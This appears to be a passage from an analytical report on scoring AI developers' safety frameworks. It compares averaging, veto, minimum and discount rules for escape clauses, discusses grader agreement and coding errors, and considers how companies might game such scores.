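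Commitments can also weaken when the people who carry them out leave. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI reduced its capacity to apply its framework, and it needed no waiver or amendment to do so.

Until OpenAI publishes the promised rewrite, nobody outside the company can say whether it will keep the adjustment clause and the leadership's powers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify that practice.

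### How often governments leave treaties

With so few cases, a grader might look for a base rate in treaty withdrawals. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted a little over 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or fewer than one for every three treaties. A multilateral treaty has at least three members and often dozens, so the chance that a particular government leaves a particular treaty is much lower. Governments evidently keep most of the agreements they are free to leave, which supports the view that a grader can infer little about conduct from an exit clause alone.

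Safety frameworks differ from treaties in ways that probably make exits more common. A government that withdraws from a treaty must usually give months of notice, and the other members can retaliate or stop cooperating. A developer that amends its framework has no such partners. It can also remove one promise and keep the rest, whereas Helfer's count covers only governments that left a treaty entirely. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026, about once every four and a half months. Most of those revisions were small and some added restrictions, but a grader who relied on the treaty figures would still greatly overestimate how long a company's promise will last.

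Treaty figures also leave out governments that stay in a treaty and quietly break it. Non-compliance could therefore be common even when few governments withdraw, and it could be common at AI companies even though none has acknowledged using a waiver.

### How far the record supports each rule

Every developer in METR's comparison has an exit, so the record can't show whether having one changes a developer's behaviour. Graders can only check whether developers with wider exits behave worse, and the two best-documented cases suggest the opposite. OpenAI's leadership clause fails the milder veto test on the looser reading, yet the company slowed its most important model at considerable expense. Anthropic's power to amend its policy passes that test, but Anthropic used that power to remove its best-known promise.

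Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are evidence against inferring from a veto, as some readers will, that a policy with a score of 0 won't influence the company that wrote it. OpenAI's definition of Critical gave its staff a threshold to test against and let journalists report that the company had committed to pausing, much as supporters of averaging would expect.

A supporter of the veto can reply that the score measures what a policy requires of a developer, not what the developer will do. On that view, OpenAI chose to slow down in August 2026, and the framework would have allowed its leadership to choose differently. The reply is consistent, but it means a regulator would learn little from the score about which developer will act responsibly next year.

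The record best supports applying the veto to amendment clauses. Companies have demonstrably used their power to rewrite their policies, and Anthropic used it on a promise that might soon have become burdensome. This supports the stricter legal test, under which a developer can't use an amendment to escape what it already owes. It gives much less support to a veto aimed only at dramatic waivers and overrides, since nobody has shown that a company used one.

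The shortage of data most weakens the case for multiplying, at least if the exit score is a probability. Constantin reports that OpenAI also tightened its controls in June 2026, as its models neared the top threshold for biology. Suppose a grader counts June and August as two occasions on which the company wanted to escape a commitment and kept it. A company with only a 22% chance of keeping its commitment each time would still do so twice about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). If Policy A's developer had the same record, the policy's discounted score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.80, which is too wide a range to rank it against Policy B.

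A grader who publishes separate scores can add a column for conduct, with a date for each entry. OpenAI's column might list an unrestricted power for leadership in the policy text, a pause in August 2026, and no public information on whether leadership has ever overridden the advisory group. Anthropic's might list a published amendment procedure, seven revisions, and the removal of the pause commitment. The entries would need regular updates. Companies that disclose more would also have more failures listed against them. For example, Anthropic's three-day delay is public only because Anthropic reported it.

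## How each rule handles coding errors and what it rewards

Graders sometimes misread the policies they score. If a rule lets one clause decide the result, a single misreading of that clause can make the result wrong.

A grader who overlooks the conditions on Policy B's exit and scores it 0 instead of the 0.8 it deserves has raised a false alarm. A miss is the opposite error, such as overlooking Policy A's override and scoring its exit 0.8 when it deserves 0. The table also gives Policy B's expected loss if graders raise a false alarm one time in ten.

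| Rule | Policy B, correct | Policy B, false alarm | Expected loss | Policy A, correct | Policy A, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Veto on the exit | 0.575 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cap of 0.3 for the exit | 0.575 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Discount | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.80 |

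The average is the steadiest rule, because either mistake moves it by only 0.20. But it gives the exit little influence, so it moves just as little when a developer really does add one. Any score that responds strongly to exits also responds strongly to mistakes about them. A supporter of the veto can add that the average ranks Policy A first whether or not the grader reads the exits correctly, so its steadiness doesn't help if that ranking is wrong.

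Most mistakes are smaller than these. If a grader credits Policy A's exit with one restriction it doesn't have, the exit scores 0.25 instead of 0. Policy A's average then rises by 0.06 and its discounted score by 0.20, but its score under the veto jumps from 0 to 0.66. If the exit deserves 0.5 and the grader gives it 0.75, the veto doesn't apply and the score rises by only 0.06. The veto is therefore more sensitive than the average only to errors that change whether an exit scores 0.

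The minimum and the geometric mean are more vulnerable to coding errors than a veto on the exit alone, because a false zero on any component brings the total to 0. If each of Policy B's four components had an independent 10% chance of a false zero, Policy B would score 0 about 34% of the time, compared with 10% under the exit veto. When a grader publishes the four scores separately, each mistake affects only one of them.

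### What graders disclose about agreement

The 10% error rate is invented. Nobody can measure the real rate without an agreed list of correct answers, so the nearest evidence is how often independent scorers give the same text the same score.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This process could hardly have produced a rate of agreement, because the reviewers were checking scores that a colleague had already assigned, and Stelling and colleagues don't report one. They concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, especially when a company's language is ambiguous. But they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so outsiders can check for misreadings.

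The Future of Life Institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts weigh the evidence as they like and keeping their grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, but it could show how much the experts disagreed by publishing the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain, without naming any reviewer.

Other graders of AI companies do report how often their scorers agreed. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments, two of them worked independently and agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no items, or 75.6%. They name ambiguous wording in the commitments as a core source of the disagreements. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, reports 85.2% agreement, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports 89.4%.

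Such percentages can flatter the graders, because two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 2023 index, kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance would have produced about 55% agreement. Kappa's correction for chance matters more when one answer is rare. Suppose two readers each classify 100 exits, each calls 10 of them unrestricted, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Kappa is then only 0.44. Of the 15 exits that at least one reader called unrestricted, they agree on just 5, and it is the unrestricted classification that triggers a veto.

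University examiners have the same problem when students must pass every part of an assessment. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But only seven students failed any part, and the overall pass/fail decisions matched students' true standing with an estimated kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.49.

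The most detailed evidence on safety frameworks comes from *Silent Revision*, whose author used language models to help code changes between versions. Two other models coded a sample of 50 changes. They agreed almost perfectly with the author on whether a change was material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on a measure similar to kappa. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, which is below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. No other person coded the changes independently, so agreement between people might be higher or lower.

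The same research shows that the effect of coding errors depends on where the cutoff is. Re-examining 249 disputed codings reduced the share of material changes that companies hadn't announced at all from 53% to 30%. The share they hadn't fully announced fell only from 67% to 64%, because most corrections changed "not at all" to "partly". Likewise, a veto is safe if readers disagree mainly about exits that score 0.5 or 0.75, but not if they disagree about which exits score 0.

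None of these projects tested whether readers agree that an exit is unrestricted. Graders could easily test this by having two people classify the same clauses separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends computing agreement before the scorers discuss their differences, using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It also advises against interpreting a small gap between totals until agreement is known. Policy A leads Policy B by 0.025 on the average, and a quarter-point error on either exit would shift that gap by more than 0.05.

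### Two readers and an adjudicator

Supporters of a veto reply that if one item decides the result, graders know to check that item most carefully. Two people can read the escape clause independently, and a third can settle any disagreement.

The table assumes that each person wrongly fails 10% of acceptable exits and wrongly passes 10% of unrestricted ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

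| Procedure | False alarms | Unrestricted exits caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10% | 90% |
| Two readers, fail if either objects | 19% | 99% |
| Two readers, fail only if both object | 1% | 81% |
| Two readers and an adjudicator | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Requiring two objections sharply reduces false alarms but lets more unrestricted exits through. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes the same trade-off in medical testing. The adjudicator largely avoids this trade-off. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, Policy B's expected loss is 0.016 under the veto, compared with 0.02 under an average with one reader.

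For twelve frameworks with one exit score each, the extra work comes to about 14 more readings, while a second reading of every SaferAI score would take 780. The real saving is smaller than that difference, because a reader has to search the whole document for exits. One OpenAI footnote exempts most models derived from a model below the High threshold from additional safety measures, and *Silent Revision* found no mention of this exit in the company's list of changes. Readers also need to check that they have the current file. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones.

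*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison in which reviewers copied data from 30 clinical trials. When two people worked independently, the error rate was 21.7 percentage points lower than when one person worked and another checked, but the work took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled results barely changed because averaging cancelled out most of the errors. This supports reserving independent double reading for an item whose errors averaging won't cancel out. The difference in error rates also suggests that SaferAI's procedure, in which colleagues check existing scores, is weaker than independent double scoring.

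This reply is weak because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* calls a strong assumption. An ambiguous clause may mislead everyone who reads it. If half of the 10% error rate comes from such clauses, two readers and an adjudicator reduce false alarms only to about 6%, and Policy B's expected loss under the veto is 0.033, again higher than under the average. The clause that lets OpenAI's leadership accept residual risk is probably ambiguous in this way. An adjudicator can choose between the strict and loose readings, but the wording will still be ambiguous.

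Appeals can bring back errors that double reading removed. Companies saw their draft scores for the 2025 transparency index, and the final scores averaged 9.7 points higher out of 100. Some of that rise may reflect new information from the companies. But companies have good reason to contest false alarms and no reason to report misses. A developer with an unrestricted exit has a 27% chance of passing at some point if it gets two fresh readings after failing the first and each of the three has a 10% chance of missing the exit. Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half the students who fell short of the requirements would still pass if they could repeat each part twice. Graders can limit these errors by also rereading some of the exits that passed.

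### When every framework scores zero

A rule can also lose information when graders make no mistakes. If a grader treats any power to amend as an unrestricted exit, all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison score 0 under the veto, the minimum, the discount and the geometric mean.

SaferAI's published totals for twelve companies give 66 pairs, only two of which are tied. Under the strict veto, all 66 would be tied. A 20% cap would leave 54 pairs distinct, but Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind would all tie. The cap would erase only the differences among the stronger policies, where regulators probably need them most.

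Graders can preserve more of the differences between policies by scoring amendment powers in steps. Research on consumer contracts already does this. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) marks a clause as potentially unfair whenever it lets an online service change its terms unilaterally, then records why, for instance because the service may change them for any reason or without warning. The next table applies an invented five-step scale to a framework with Policy A's thresholds, safeguards and verification.

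| Power to amend | Exit score | Average | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, without an announcement | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Announcement within 30 days afterwards | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Publication by the day the change takes effect | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 30 days' notice in advance | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| The same notice, and no change for models already past a threshold | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

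The quarter-point rule would give the three middle versions the same 0.25, since each has only a notice requirement. The finer scale separates them by facts readers can check, such as a stated number of days, so it needn't cause many more disagreements.

The scale still gives points for notice without checking whether the notice is complete. *Silent Revision* examined eight revisions that companies had explained publicly and found that the explanations failed to fully identify 64% of the material changes. They missed or only partly identified 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. A grader could therefore give the points for notice only to developers that promise to list every change or publish a marked-up copy. Anthropic has published such copies for most of its revisions since May 2025, but not for version 3.0, which removed its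 pause commitment.

Greco and colleagues offer another way to keep small differences from having large effects. They compare texts in pairs and count a small lead on one component as a partial preference, which grows to a full one as the lead widens. The more gradually the preference grows, the more a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. If it grows linearly until the lead reaches 1, Policy A beats Policy B by 0.025, which is the difference between their averages.

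### What one more improvement earns

A developer that cares about its score will ask which change raises it most. The table shows what three changes would earn.

| Rule | Policy A: thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0 | Policy A: exit from 0 to 0.25 | Policy B: thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Veto on the exit | 0 | 0.66 | 0.025 |
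| Cap of 0.3 for the exit | 0 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Discount | 0 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.026 |

Under the averaging rule, completely closing an escape clause raises a policy's score by at most the clause's weight, which is 0.25 here. A developer that wants to keep its override can still raise Policy A's score by 0.15 by getting full marks on everything else.

Under the veto, the same work does not raise the score until the developer restricts the exit. Supporters of the veto want this pressure to restrict the exit, but if the chief executive refuses to give up the override, staff cannot use the score to argue for any other reform. The minimum also discourages useful work in Policy B, because better thresholds do not raise the score while safeguards and verification remain at 0.5.

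The veto also gives a large reward for a weak first restriction. Policy A's developer could gain 0.66 by promising to announce waivers after the fact, which is far less demanding than accepting outside consent. Under the discount, that promise earns 0.20 and each further restriction earns another 0.20, so the developer has a reason to keep adding them. The stricter legal test would also prevent the large reward, because a promise to announce waivers afterwards wouldn't pass it.

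### How developers might respond

Developers can also raise a score by changing a policy's text without further limiting what they can do. Companies have made several such changes, but nobody has shown that they made any of them to get a better score.

| Possible response | Documented changes | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Use vaguer wording | Google DeepMind replaced a promise that safety cases "will be updated" with one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary" | That a company would soften its promises so it could delete an exit |
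| Use another document | Anthropic's commitments on security audits moved from its main policy to its compliance framework in a looser form | That a company would move an exit out of the text that graders score |
| Drop thresholds | xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft | That a company would drop a threshold because it had to give up an exit |

Moving an escape clause to another document has the same effect on the score as a grader missing it. This would raise Policy A's score by 0.20 under the average and 0.80 under the veto, so the harsher rule rewards hiding the clause four times as much. Graders can reduce this incentive by reading every document that a framework relies on for deployment decisions.

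Vaguer wording is easier to catch if graders mark it down. Suppose Policy A's developer narrows the escape clause until it scores 0.8 but hedges the safeguards until they score 0.3. The policy's average rises from 0.60 to 0.675, and its score under the veto rises from 0 to 0.675. Part of that gain is fair, because the developer can no longer waive its precise thresholds or its promises of outside checks. But it may be almost as free as before to decide what protection a dangerous model gets.

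The veto and the discount can both give a policy credit even if it has no thresholds. If Policy A's developer narrows its exit enough to score 0.8 on that item and deletes every threshold, the policy scores 0.575 under the average and the veto and 0.40 under the discount. Policy B gets the same scores, although Policy A no longer defines what would count as a dangerous model. The minimum and the geometric mean would give Policy A 0. A grader who prefers a veto on exits could fix this by adding a second veto for policies with no thresholds.

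A company can also make a threshold less precise without removing it. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", then replaced the figures with "historical rates". xAI replaced a limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Under any rule that mainly penalizes escape clauses, a company can gain freedom by deleting a number, with little effect on its score.

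Scores may also encourage promises that a developer doesn't expect to keep. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment can prompt companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They suggest that companies outside the frontier may write ambitious policies more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. A veto could make this worse, since a company that never expects to build a Critical model gives up little by deleting its escape clause.

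OpenAI's planned rewrite of its policy may provide some evidence about how companies respond to grades. If the new text drops the leadership's override, as the Future of Life Institute recommended, graders can check whether the company also weakened its thresholds or moved the override power elsewhere. They couldn't be sure the grade caused the change, though, because the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI other reasons to revise the policy.
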